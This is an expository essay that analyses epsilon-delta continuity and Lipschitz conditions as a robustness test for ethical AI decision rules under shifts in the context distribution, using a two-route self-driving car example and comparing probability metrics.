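# Epsilon-Delta Continuity as a Test of Robust Decisions When the Distribution of Inputs Shifts

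## The criterion and the ideas it uses

Epsilon-delta continuity is the standard mathematical definition of a function without jumps. Mathematicians developed it in the nineteenth century, when they replaced an intuitive notion of gradual change with a condition they could check. A function meets the condition if, for any chosen tolerance, its output stays within that tolerance whenever the input moves by less than some matching amount.

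The same condition can serve as a test of decisions. The input is a set of probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian is on a given street, and the output is the decision a person or machine bases on them. These probabilities are nearly always estimates, and the circumstances behind them change. For example, a street that is empty on Sunday morning fills up when a school lets out on Monday. A decision rule passes the test if, for any limit set on how much its decisions may change, all small enough changes in the probabilities keep the decisions within that limit.

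Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, put this test forward for AI systems that have to make ethical decisions. The three researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, outline a system that holds probabilities over the situations it may be in, attaches weights to moral priorities such as avoiding harm, and picks an action from the two together. They call such a system robust if it meets the following condition:

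For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if |P(C) − P(C′)| < δ, then |F(D|C) − F(D|C′)| < ε.

P(C) stands for the probabilities of the possible contexts, and P(C′) for the same probabilities after a shift. F(D|C) is the decision function, and vertical bars around a difference denote its size. One first chooses ε, the largest acceptable change in the decision, and then looks for a δ, a limit on the shift that keeps the decision within that tolerance. The system meets the criterion if such a δ exists for every ε, however small. The formula does not specify what kind of object F returns or how to measure the difference between two distributions, and the strictness of the criterion depends on both.

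### Contexts and their probabilities

A context is the set of circumstances a decision depends on. Upreti and colleagues call these "circumstantial dicta" and give the examples of the road conditions a car encounters and the state of a hospital patient. A context distribution assigns a probability to each possible context, and these probabilities add up to 1.

That requirement restricts the list of contexts, because the arithmetic works only if exactly one context holds at a time. The paper's medical example lists a patient in critical condition and a patient with a history of heart disease as separate contexts. A patient can easily fit both, so their probabilities could add up to more than 1. It is therefore safer to treat each context as a complete description, such as critical with a history of heart disease or critical without one, which gives four contexts in all.

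### Losses and the choice of an action

A loss is a number that measures how bad a given action is in a given context. Many economists and AI researchers use utility instead, which is the loss with its sign reversed, so minimising loss is the same as maximising utility.

A decision-maker who does not know which context holds can compare actions by their expected loss. An action's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each context, each multiplied by the probability of that context. De Finetti insisted in *Bayesianism* (1974) that this is ordinary bookkeeping, in which the probability of an uncertain gain or loss is its price, as in an insurance policy. An insurer records a one-in-two-hundred chance of a claim for 10,000 as an expected loss of 50.

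The usual rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) traces this rule to the axioms of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The paper identifies the rule's weakness as its assumption that the decision-maker has specified the probabilities with perfect precision. Nobody can do that, so it matters how a decision rule behaves when the probabilities are slightly wrong.

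Upreti and colleagues use the same rule in the language of utility, with one more layer. Their system also carries "ethical prescripts", moral objectives such as protecting pedestrians, and each prescript e has a weight P(e|c) that depends on the context c. The expected utility of an action a is then a double sum:

U(a) = Σ_c Σ_e P(c) · P(e|c) · u(a|c,e)

In each context, the sum over prescripts gives a single number for each action, and the negative of that number is a loss. If the moral weights within each context stay fixed, a shift in P(C) changes only how much each loss counts. To study such shifts, one can therefore fold the ethical layer into the losses and use a table with one loss for each action in each context.

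A decision function takes a context, or a whole distribution of contexts, and returns either one action or a set of probabilities from which the system draws an action. The paper allows both kinds of output. One of its formulas selects the action with the highest expected utility, and another gives every available action some probability of selection.

### A car with two routes

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that must take either Route A or Route B. Three principles govern the choice, in order of priority: keep human casualties low, keep physical damage low, and interfere as little as possible with the car's course. If nobody is on either route, the car takes Route B to limit physical damage, but if there are pedestrians on Route B, it takes Route A. Later scenarios put three people on one route and two on the other, or give their ages and professions, which raises disputes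 familiar from the trolley problem.

In all of these scenarios, the car has information about who is on the road. To study shifting probabilities, we need a simpler example in which this is uncertain. Suppose Route A always results in a loss of 1, say for a scraped barrier. Route B results in a loss of 10 if a pedestrian is on it, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Upreti and colleagues. They are not a realistic comparison of an injured person with a scraped barrier.

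Route A has a loss of 1 in both contexts, so its expected loss is 1 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1. Route B's expected loss is 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p. The two are equal when p = 0.1.

| Probability p of a pedestrian on Route B | Expected loss of Route A | Expected loss of Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | A |

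The car should therefore take Route B while p is below 0.1 and switch to Route A once p is above 0.1. A more realistic loss only moves the switching point. If the loss from hitting the pedestrian is 1,000 instead of 10, the car should switch at p = 0.001.

With only two contexts, the number p fixes the context distribution, and a shift is a change from p to another value p′. The formula applies in the same way whether more people have started to use the street or an engineer has recalibrated the sensor used for the estimate while use of the street has stayed the same.

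### Continuity in numbers

The area of a square tile shows how ε and δ are related. A tile with a side of x metres has an area of x² square metres, so a side of 1 metre gives an area of 1 square metre. Suppose a customer orders a tile of this size and will accept an error in the area of up to 0.3 square metres. Then ε is 0.3, and δ is a limit on the error in the side that keeps the area within that tolerance.

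The error in the area is |x² − 1|, which equals |x − 1| × (x + 1). As long as the side is less than 2 metres, x + 1 is less than 3, so the error in the area is less than three times the error in the side. Cutting to within 0.1 metres is therefore accurate enough. The worst cases, sides of 0.9 and 1.1, have areas of 0.81 and 1.21. If the customer allows an error of only 0.003, the tiler can cut to within 0.001 metres. For any tolerance ε up to 3, δ = ε/3 works, and for any larger ε, δ = 1 works. Since the tiler can meet every tolerance, area is a continuous function of the side at 1 metre.

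Suppose a postal tariff charges 1 for a letter of up to 100 grams and 2 for a heavier one. At exactly 100 grams, no δ works for ε = 0.5, because any added weight, however small, raises the price by 1. The tariff is therefore discontinuous at that weight. It is continuous everywhere else. For example, a letter of 60 grams can gain or lose 30 grams without changing the price.

### A theorem that still needs a proof

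The robustness criterion is the third of five "desired theorems" in the paper, which Upreti and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Agents and Artificial Intelligence. The other four describe different properties of the same system. Ethical consistency means that the system gives the moral objectives similar weights in similar contexts. Decision optimality means that it selects the decision with the highest expected utility. Convergence means that it settles on one decision in a context after enough exposure to that context. Alignment with human judgment means that its decisions correlate with people's decisions above a set threshold.

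"Desired" is an accurate word for all five, because the paper gives a proof strategy for each and proves none. For robustness, there is nothing definite to prove yet, since what the paper calls a theorem has the form of a definition of when a system counts as robust. A theorem would have to name a particular decision function, or a class of them, and show that it meets the condition.

Their strategy begins with a sensitivity analysis: change P(C) a little and observe what happens to F(D|C). From there they want to derive a Lipschitz condition, which is a fixed limit on how strongly the output can respond to the input. It holds if there is a constant K such that

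|F(D|C) − F(D|C′)| ≤ K × |P(C) − P(C′)|.

For tiles with sides of up to 2 metres, for example, the difference in area is at most 4 times the difference in side, so K = 4 works. Once K is known, the criterion follows from setting δ = ε/K, because any shift smaller than δ then changes the decision by less than K × ε/K, which is ε.

That last step is sound, but the difficulty is in finding K. Testing some shifts can suggest a value, but a proof needs a bound that also covers untested shifts. Upreti and colleagues do not derive a K for any decision function, and the car example gives some reason to wonder whether one always exists. Decision optimality requires the same system to pick the best action, and the best action changes from one route to the other at p = 0.1.

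The authors also write that a system with this property can handle minor variations in context and remain trustworthy across similar situations. The formula alone supports a weaker claim, because it compares one decision with another and has no term for whether either decision was good.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is about fifty years older than its use for ethical AI, and it grew out of a concern that people's opinions are imprecise. *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1976) opens with a remark by de Finetti, who regarded all probabilities as degrees of belief. He wrote that people who share this view should recognise that "any opinion (so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable", and so should also ask how the answer changes when the opinion varies within a reasonable neighbourhood. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*,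 had already formalised a similar question for estimators, the procedures that turn data into an estimate. He defined robustness using a distance between probability distributions and linked it to continuity. Kadane and Chuang took the question into decision theory. They considered a person who states a loss function and an opinion, both only approximately, and hopes that the errors will not lead to substantially worse decisions. They called a decision problem stable when that hope holds, and described stability as a particular kind of continuity, which concerns the loss from a decision rather than the decision itself. Their technical report became a journal article (Kadane and Chuang, 1978), which Watson and Holmes count as part of robust Bayesian statistics, the study of how conclusions depend on initial opinions. Upreti and colleagues cite neither Hampel nor Kadane and Chuang; for the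 Lipschitz condition in their robustness criterion, they cite textbooks on analysis and convex optimisation.

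## What the formula can mean and how much it demands

The two halves of the robustness formula do not match. The left half concerns a shift in the context distribution, P(C), while the right half concerns F(D|C), which Upreti and colleagues describe as the decision function "given the context C". Because this function takes a context as its input, changing P(C) does not change it. For example, a car that takes Route A whenever there is a pedestrian on Route B does so whether pedestrians are rare or common.

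If C and C′ are read literally, as two single contexts, the result is absurd. Suppose a pedestrian is on Route B with probability 0.5. "Pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" then have the same probability, so |P(C) − P(C′)| is 0, which is less than every δ. To pass the test, the car would have to make the same decision with and without a pedestrian on the road.

There are three sensible ways to repair the formula. The first is to keep the decision rule fixed and measure how often it leads to each decision as the mix of contexts changes. The second is to examine a decision that the system computes from the whole distribution. The third is to compare the system's responses to two slightly different contexts. These tests are very different, and one of them is impossible to fail.

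### A fixed rule in a changing mix of contexts

Suppose the car can see the road and takes Route B unless there is a pedestrian on it, in which case it takes Route A. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, the car takes Route A with probability p. If p rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the share of trips on Route A rises from 9% to 11%.

Every fixed rule is at least this stable. Let F(D|c) be the probability that the rule leads to decision D in context c, which is 0 or 1 if the rule involves no randomness. The overall probability of D is then an average over contexts:

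Q(D) = Σ_c P(c) · F(D|c)

After a shift from P to P′, the overall probability is Q′(D), the same sum with P′ in place of P. Q′(D) differs from Q(D) by at most the total variation distance between P and P′, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under P′.

To prove this, write the difference as

Q(D) − Q′(D) = Σ_c (P(c) − P′(c)) · F(D|c).

Contexts that have become more likely contribute a negative amount or nothing, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. In the remaining contexts, F(D|c) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the sum either. The result is the sum of P(c) − P′(c) over the contexts that have become less likely. This equals the probability under P that one of those contexts holds, minus the same probability under P′, so it is at most the total variation distance. Swapping P and P′ gives the same bound for Q′(D)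 − Q(D). The argument follows HDS's *Exercise 3.13* (2020), a worked exercise in high-dimensional statistics, which covers all functions with values between 0 and 1.

Suppose the probability that Route B is clear falls from 0.90 to 0.85, while the probability of one pedestrian rises from 0.08 to 0.10 and the probability of several rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The total variation distance is 0.05, which equals the drop in the probability of a clear road. A car that avoids Route B whenever anyone is on it takes Route A on 10% of trips before the shift and 15% after, the largest change the proof allows. A car that avoids Route B only when several people are on it takes Route A on 2% of trips before the shift and 5% after.

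Every fixed rule therefore meets the robustness criterion with δ = ε. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact Lipschitz constant as the largest total variation distance between the rule's outputs in any two contexts. A car that always takes Route A when there is a pedestrian and Route B when there is none has a constant of 1. If it takes Route A with probability 0.9 when there is a pedestrian and 0.2 when there is none, its overall probability of taking Route A is 0.2 + 0.7p, where p is the probability of a pedestrian, and the constant is 0.7. A car that always takes Route B has a constant of 0.

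Grosse and colleagues study methods for protecting personal data, where a small constant is desirable because it means the output reveals little about the input. For a car, a small constant means the route hardly depends on who is on the road.

The test also does not separate good rules from harmful ones. A car that takes Route B exactly when there is a pedestrian on it has a constant of 1, the same as the car that avoids pedestrians, so both pass. With the losses used earlier (1 for Route A, 10 for hitting a pedestrian on Route B), the careful car has an expected loss of p and the harmful one has an expected loss of 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. At p = 0.1 these are 0.1 and 1.9. A car that always takes Route B gets the best possible stability score.

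### A decision computed from the distribution

Suppose the car cannot see Route B and must choose based on p alone. The input to its decision function is then the distribution itself, so the formula should have F(D|P) instead of F(D|C).

This reading fits most of what Upreti and colleagues write. Their expected-utility rule selects one action for all contexts, and the sensitivity analysis in their proof strategy would be pointless if the decision did not depend on P(C).

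The proof for fixed rules does not apply when the system computes its decision from the distribution. It relied on Q(D) being an average of fixed numbers, with the distribution supplying only the weights, but now those numbers can change when the distribution does. With the same losses as before, the car's best choice is Route B at p = 0.09 and Route A at p = 0.11. Under the fixed rule, this shift in p would move 2% of trips to Route A, but here it moves all trips.

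Whether a system passes therefore depends on the function it uses, which makes the criterion demanding. In the car example, let f(p) be the probability that the car takes Route A when the probability of a pedestrian is p. The total variation distance between the distributions for p and p′ is then |p − p′|. With more contexts, the choice of distance measure starts to matter.

### Similar contexts and Ethical Consistency

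The remaining possibility is that the context itself changes slightly, for example when a pedestrian stands 2.1 metres from the kerb instead of 2 metres. Upreti and colleagues have a separate condition for this, the desired theorem they call Ethical Consistency. It uses a measure of distance d(C₁, C₂) between contexts and requires a constant L such that

‖P(E|C₁) − P(E|C₂)‖ ≤ L · d(C₁, C₂).

P(E|C) is the set of moral weights in context C, and the double bars measure the difference between two such sets, for instance by total variation. If there are only two objectives, and the weight on protecting pedestrians is 0.80 at 2 metres and 0.79 at 2.1 metres, the total variation is 0.01 over 0.1 metres, so an L of 0.1 per metre is enough for that pair of contexts.

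The closest established parallel comes from research on discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines a classifier as fair if similar people have similar chances of each outcome, such as being offered a particular credit card. For any two people, the distance between their outcome probabilities must be no greater than the distance between the people. The paper describes justifying the measure of distance between people as one of the most challenging parts of the framework, and suggests that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. It also notes that a classifier can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same outcome probabilities. A car that gives its moral objectives the same weights everywhere would be consistent in the same trivial way.

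Stable moral weights do not guarantee stable decisions. Suppose the weight on protecting pedestrians is 0.501 in one context and 0.499 in a similar one, with the rest on limiting physical damage. Protecting pedestrians favours Route A, and limiting damage favours Route B by an equal amount. A system that randomly picks one objective to follow, with probabilities equal to the weights, takes Route A with probability 0.501 in the first context and 0.499 in the second. Dwork and colleagues show more generally that any further processing of a randomly drawn outcome preserves their condition. But the expected-utility rule of Upreti and colleagues combines the weighted utilities before choosing, so it selects Route A in the first context and Route B in the second, although the weights differ by only 0.002.

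The epsilon-delta condition also holds for every decision function if the list of contexts is finite, as it is in the paper. Let m be the smallest distance between two different contexts. If δ = m, any two contexts less than δ apart are the same context, so the condition is always met. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, make this point about programs that take whole numbers as input, where the only arbitrarily small change is no change at all. The Lipschitz version has the same problem, because total variation never exceeds 1 and L = 1/m therefore always works. Ethical Consistency constrains decisions only when someone fixes both the distance between contexts and an acceptable L in advance.

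Continuity is still a nontrivial requirement for decisions computed from a distribution. Even with two contexts, the probability p of one of them can take any value from 0 to 1, so every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it.

### One δ for every starting point

The published formula does not specify whether δ may depend on the starting distribution. Continuity at a point allows this, since it only requires that some δ exist for each starting distribution and each ε. Uniform continuity is stricter, because for each ε a single δ must work for all starting distributions.

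Researchers who verify computer programs have called both versions "continuity". *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) lets δ depend on the program's starting state. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2012) requires one δ for all pairs of inputs.

The car example shows the difference. Suppose the car takes Route B when p is below 0.1 and Route A when p is above 0.1, leaving aside p = 0.1 for now. If p is 0.09, any shift smaller than 0.01 leaves the decision unchanged, so δ = 0.01 works. At 0.099, δ can be at most 0.001, and at 0.0999 it can be at most 0.0001. Every starting point has a δ that works, but no single δ works for all of them. This is a problem for an operator who has only an estimate of p and so does not know which δ applies.

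The two versions agree if the list of contexts is finite and the decision function is continuous at every distribution. This is a case of the Heine–Cantor theorem. For the car, suppose that for some ε no single δ works. Then there are pairs of values of p, closer and closer together, for which f differs by at least ε. All these values lie between 0 and 1, so infinitely many of the pairs must cluster around some value p*, also between 0 and 1. Pairs arbitrarily close to p* then have outputs at least ε apart, so f cannot be continuous at p*. In the earlier example, the pairs cluster around 0.1, the one value left out of that example.

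The same argument works for any finite number of contexts. A distribution over n contexts is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is bounded and includes its edges. So it makes no difference which version Upreti and colleagues meant, provided the condition has to hold at every distribution.

The order of ε and δ matters much more. If a designer had to first choose a single δ that worked for every ε, any two distributions less than δ apart would have to produce exactly the same decision. One can get from any distribution to any other in steps smaller than δ, so only a system that ignores its input and makes the same decision for every distribution could pass the test.

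### Why "proportionately" needs a Lipschitz constant

In words, Upreti and colleagues define a system as robust if small variations in P(C) lead to "proportionately small changes" in the decision. Their formula does not require the changes to be proportionate. It requires some δ for every ε, but δ may shrink much faster than ε.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues addressed the same gap in their 2011 paper. They call continuity "too weak" for many settings and define a program as K-robust if changing its input by any amount changes its output by at most K times that amount, which is a Lipschitz condition. K may depend on the size of the input, such as the number of items in a list, but not on the values. They give eˣ and x² as examples of functions that are continuous but not robust, because both get steeper without limit as x grows.

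Those two examples cause no problem when the input is a probability, because between 0 and 1 the slope of x² is at most 2 and that of eˣ is at most about 2.72. The square root is a better example because it is steepest near zero.

Suppose the car takes Route A with probability √p. As p rises from 0 to 0.0001, this probability rises from 0 to 0.01, so to keep the change below ε = 0.01, δ can be no larger than 0.0001. For ε = 0.001, it can be no larger than 0.000001. In general, δ = ε² works from every starting point, so the function is uniformly continuous and meets the published criterion. But it has no Lipschitz constant, meaning that no fixed multiple of the change in input always bounds the change in output. A shift from 0 to 0.0001 changes the output by 100 times as much as the input, a shift from 0 to 0.000001 changes it by 1,000 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as the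 shift shrinks.

Proof that a rule has some Lipschitz constant K is also of little use to an operator who does not know its value. A car might never take Route A when p is at most 0.1, always take it when p is at least 0.1001, and raise the probability linearly in between. The slope between those two points is 1/0.0001, so the Lipschitz constant is 10,000. With ε = 0.01, δ is only 0.000001, a hundredth of what the square-root rule allows. The square-root rule permits larger shifts than this steep rule for every ε between 0.0001 and 1, even though only the steep rule satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

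To find K for a decision function written as a program, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that a program is K-robust exactly when it is continuous and each path through its code is K-robust. The steep rule has three paths, with slopes of 0, 10,000 and 0, and their outputs agree where they meet, so K = 10,000. A rule that sends the car down Route B when p is at most 0.1 and down Route A when p is higher has two paths, each with a slope of 0. Each path is K-robust, but the whole rule is not K-robust for any K because the outputs differ at the switch.

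The answer also depends on which output we measure. In the same paper, the length of the shortest path through a network is robust because if no link changes by more than ε, the length changes by at most N × ε, where N is the number of links. But the shortest path itself is not robust for any K, because a tiny change in one link can make a different path the shortest.

### A fixed tolerance for a fixed shift

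An engineer may only need to know that shifts up to a certain size change the decision by no more than a certain amount. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this standard robustness and distinguish it from Lipschitz robustness. A function with Lipschitz constant K has standard robustness with a tolerance of K × s, because a shift of at most s changes its output by at most that amount. The reverse does not hold, because a function can jump and still stay within the tolerance.

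The table applies the different conditions to five possible rules for the car.

| Probability of taking Route A | Largest δ for ε = 0.01 | Smallest Lipschitz constant | Largest possible change if p shifts by at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| √p | 0.0001 | none | 0.1 |
| 0 up to p = 0.1, rising steadily to 1 at p = 0.1001 | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.50 up to p = 0.1, then 0.55 | none | none | 0.05 |
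| 0 up to p = 0.1, then 1 | none | none | 1 |

Suppose the engineer expects shifts of up to 0.01 and will accept a change of up to 0.1 in the probability of taking Route A. The rule that jumps from 0.50 to 0.55 is acceptable, but the published criterion rejects it because it is discontinuous. The criterion accepts the steep rule, which is continuous and even has a Lipschitz constant, although a shift within the expected range can change its probability by more than 0.1.

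Casadio and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of robustness in practice. They trained eight small neural networks to classify images of clothing or traffic signs, and used a verification program to check small changes to the images. None of the networks met the Lipschitz condition for any image. Yet the two networks trained towards that condition met the fixed tolerance for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, compared with 0.5% and 0% for networks with ordinary training. Networks of this type consist of linear pieces, so they always have some Lipschitz constant. They failed the Lipschitz condition because the constant the researchers required was too strict for them.

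Gazeau and colleagues combine the two approaches. For inputs at most δ apart, their condition limits the change in output to k times the change in input, plus a fixed allowance ε. They introduced the allowance partly for programs that search for an answer in small steps. Such a program can be accurate to within one step, but it has no Lipschitz constant because its output moves in jumps. In the car example, k = 1 with an allowance of 0.05 would permit the jump from 0.50 to 0.55 but rule out a complete switch from one route to the other.

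## How the size of a shift limits the change in expected loss

When the probability of a pedestrian on Route B passes 0.1, the car's best action switches from one route to the other, but both routes have the same expected loss at 0.1. An operator who cares about harm rather than the route can therefore apply the epsilon-delta condition to expected loss instead of to the action. Whether the condition holds, and with what constant, depends on how one measures the shift from P to P′. Gibbs and Su (2002) compare ten such measures in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. Of these, total variation, Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler and Prokhorov recur in work on robust decisions.

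### Total variation and the range of the loss

Total variation distance already gave a limit on how often a fixed rule takes each route. That proof covered any quantity between 0 and 1, and a change of scale extends it to losses. Let L(a, P) be the expected loss of action a under P, and let R be the range of the action's loss, meaning its largest loss in any context minus its smallest. Subtract the smallest loss from all of them and divide by R. The results lie between 0 and 1, so their average changes by at most the total variation distance. Undoing the change of scale gives

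|L(a, P′) − L(a, P)| ≤ R × TV(P, P′).

Route B has a loss of 10 or 0, so its range is 10. If p rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the total variation distance is 0.02 and Route B's expected loss rises from 0.9 to 1.1. This increase equals the bound, 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Route A has a loss of 1 in both contexts, so its range is 0 and no shift changes its expected loss.

If a loss can grow without limit, R is infinite and the bound is useless. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors define total variation distance as twice the quantity used here, so a constant from one paper may be wrong by a factor of two in another.

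### Wasserstein distance and gradual losses

Total variation distance is the smallest share of probability that must move to turn P into P′, no matter how far it moves. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far it moves, so it requires a distance between contexts, such as metres between two positions. It is the smallest average distance that probability can move to turn P into P′. For example, moving a share of 0.2 by 3 metres adds 0.6 metres to this average.

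Suppose an action's loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance between contexts, so that K is a Lipschitz constant. A share w of probability that moves a distance d then changes the expected loss by at most w × K × d. Adding up all the moves gives

|L(a, P′) − L(a, P)| ≤ K × W(P, P′).

If a loss rises by 10 per metre and every position shifts by 0.01 metres, the expected loss changes by at most 0.1, even if the loss has no upper limit. The bound fails for losses that jump. If Route B has a loss of 0 while the pedestrian stands behind the kerb and 10 as soon as they are past it, any step across the kerb, however small, changes the loss by 10, so no constant K can limit the change in loss per metre.

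### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Prokhorov distance

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to P′ is

KL(P, P′) = Σ_c P(c) × log(P(c)/P′(c)),

with natural logarithms. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the distributions changes its value. With pedestrian probabilities of 0.09 and 0.11 it is 0.00216 in one direction and 0.00230 in the other. It is infinite if P gives some probability to a context to which P′ gives none.

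Gibbs and Su attribute to Kullback the inequality that twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The expected loss of an action therefore changes by at most R × √(KL/2), where R is the range of the loss. In the car example, this limit is 0.33 and the actual change is 0.2. Like the total variation bound, this bound gives no limit when R is infinite.

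Prokhorov distance is the most permissive of the four. It is the smallest ε for which one can turn P into P′ by moving all but a share ε of the probability a distance of at most ε. The remaining share can move any distance. To bound the change in expected loss, one needs the loss to have both a limited range R and a Lipschitz constant K. The short moves then change the expected loss by at most K × ε and the remaining share changes it by at most R × ε, for a total of at most (K + R) × ε.

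This distance matters because it corresponds to weak convergence. A sequence of distributions converges weakly if the average of every bounded continuous function converges. In the contexts considered here, this happens exactly when the Prokhorov distance to the limit shrinks to 0.

### A sensor offset and an outlier

Suppose the context is a position in metres, and P puts all the probability at 0. A sensor offset moves all the probability to 0.01. An outlier shift moves 1% of it to 10,000.

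| Measure of the shift from P to P′ | Sensor offset | Outlier shift | What the loss must have for a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.01 | a limited range |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 | 100 | a Lipschitz constant |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | about 0.01 | a limited range |
| Prokhorov | 0.01 | 0.01 | both |

The offset is as large as a shift can be in total variation, but it changes a loss of 1 per metre by only 0.01. The outlier shift is small in total variation, and it changes the average of a loss that never exceeds 10 by at most 0.1. But it raises the average of a loss of 1 per metre from 0 to 100. Both shifts are small in Prokhorov distance, so neither condition on the loss is enough by itself for that distance. The Kullback–Leibler entry for the outlier depends on the direction. The divergence from P′ to P is infinite because P gives no probability to 10,000.

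For a finite list of contexts, Gibbs and Su show that the Wasserstein distance is at least the smallest gap between contexts times the total variation distance, and at most the largest gap times the total variation distance. If 0, 0.01 and 10,000 are the only possible positions, the offset reaches the lower limit (0.01 × 1) and the outlier shift reaches the upper one (10,000 × 0.01). These bounds imply that a function that is continuous under one distance is also continuous under the other. The values of δ can still be very different, since the ratio between the two distances varies by a factor of a million in this example.

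### Why a stricter distance makes an easier test

The robustness criterion restricts the output only for shifts smaller than δ, so it is easier to meet under a distance that counts fewer shifts as small. Prokhorov distance never exceeds total variation distance, so any δ that works for Prokhorov also works for total variation. The reverse does not hold, because the sensor offset is small in Prokhorov distance but not in total variation. If δ works for total variation, 2δ² works for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because any shift with a divergence below 2δ² has a total variation distance below δ. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, call this divergence "a very restrictive distance measure" for that reason, but much of the work on robust control uses it.

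In the extreme case where any two different distributions are 1 apart, every decision function passes, so the test is uninformative, as it was for a finite list of contexts. A designer can make a similar choice for the distance between contexts. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) points out that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different contexts are 1 apart.

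Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, report that researchers generally find total variation too strict and weak convergence more appropriate. The right choice for a deployed system depends on the shifts its operator expects. Passing the test under total variation gives little assurance about a camera that overestimates distances by a centimetre, because this error can shift its readings by a total variation distance of 1.

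### The optimal value

The bounds so far concern one action at a time. The optimal value V(P), the lowest expected loss achievable under P, inherits them. Suppose that no action's expected loss changes by more than b when P shifts to P′, and let a be the best action under P. Then

V(P′) ≤ L(a, P′) ≤ L(a, P) + b = V(P) + b.

The same argument with P and P′ swapped gives V(P) ≤ V(P′) + b, so the optimal value also changes by at most b. The bound b can be the total variation distance times the largest range of any action's loss, or the Wasserstein distance times the largest Lipschitz constant of any action's loss.

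For the car, V equals 10p for p up to 0.1 and 1 for larger p. As p goes from 0.09 to 0.11, V rises from 0.9 to 1, which is half the increase the bound allows. V is continuous at p = 0.1, even though the best route changes there.

Kara and Yüksel prove the same result for control problems in which the decision-maker sees only a noisy signal of the context. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, calls the optimal value "generalized entropy" and bounds its change in terms of several divergences, the Wasserstein distance and a distance tailored to the available actions and losses. Xu then uses these bounds to analyse how much worse a learned rule is than the best one.

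If a loss has neither a limited range nor a Lipschitz constant, the optimal value can jump even as both distances shrink to 0. This example simplifies one by Kara and Yüksel. Someone has to guess a number, and the loss is the squared error. Under P the number is certainly 0, so the best guess is 0 and the optimal value is 0. The shift moves a share 1/n of the probability from 0, half to √n and half to −√n. For n = 10,000, a share of 0.0001 moves a distance of 100, so the total variation distance is 0.0001 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. The best guess is still 0, but its expected loss is now 0.0001 × 100² = 1. As n grows, both distances approach 0, but the optimal value stays at 1.

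### The cost of acting on an outdated distribution

The excess loss is the expected loss of the action taken minus the optimal value, both under the true distribution. In the guessing example, a person who did not notice the shift would have an excess loss of zero, because the best guess did not change.

Let a be the best action under P and a′ the best under P′. Define g(c) as the loss of a minus the loss of a′ in context c. Since a is best under P, the average of g under P is at most 0. The excess loss from taking a when P′ is true is the average of g under P′. It follows that

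excess loss ≤ (average of g under P′) − (average of g under P) ≤ range of g × TV(P, P′).

Suppose the car's estimate of p is still 0.09 when the true value is 0.11. The car takes Route B, which has an expected loss of 1.1, while Route A has an expected loss of 1, so the excess loss is 0.1. Route B's loss is 9 higher than Route A's if there is a pedestrian and 1 lower if there is none. The range of g is therefore 10, and since the estimate is off by 0.02, the bound is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The excess loss equals the bound if the car's estimate is exactly 0.1, where the two routes tie, and it takes Route B when the true probability is higher.

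Kara and Yüksel give a cruder bound that does not require knowing a′. In the notation used here, it is four times the largest loss times the total variation distance, or 0.8 for the same shift.

So the car passes the criterion if the output is excess loss, because δ = ε/10 works for any tolerance ε from every starting point. The constant grows with the size of the possible losses, however. If hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, the range of g is 1,000 and δ shrinks to ε/1,000. A car that estimates p = 0.0009 takes Route B. If the true probability is 0.0209, the same shift of 0.02 as before, the excess loss is 19.9, almost twenty times the loss on the safe route.

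### Errors that accumulate over many steps

An error in the starting distribution can affect a long series of decisions. Kara and Yüksel consider an endless series in which a loss one step later counts β times as much, for some β below 1. Both of their bounds then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 10 if β = 0.9. These bounds cover only errors in the starting distribution. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) reports that robustness can fail when the error is in the model of how one state leads to the next, even if that error shrinks to zero in total variation.

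A small Wasserstein distance guarantees less about the loss over many steps. In an example adapted from Kara and Yüksel, a vehicle's position error doubles at every step, no action can correct it, and the loss is the error in metres, capped at 1. A vehicle that starts with no error never has a loss, but one that starts about a millimetre off is a metre off after ten steps, and its long-run average loss is 1. A smaller nonzero initial error only delays this, so the long-run average loss is discontinuous at an initial error of 0.

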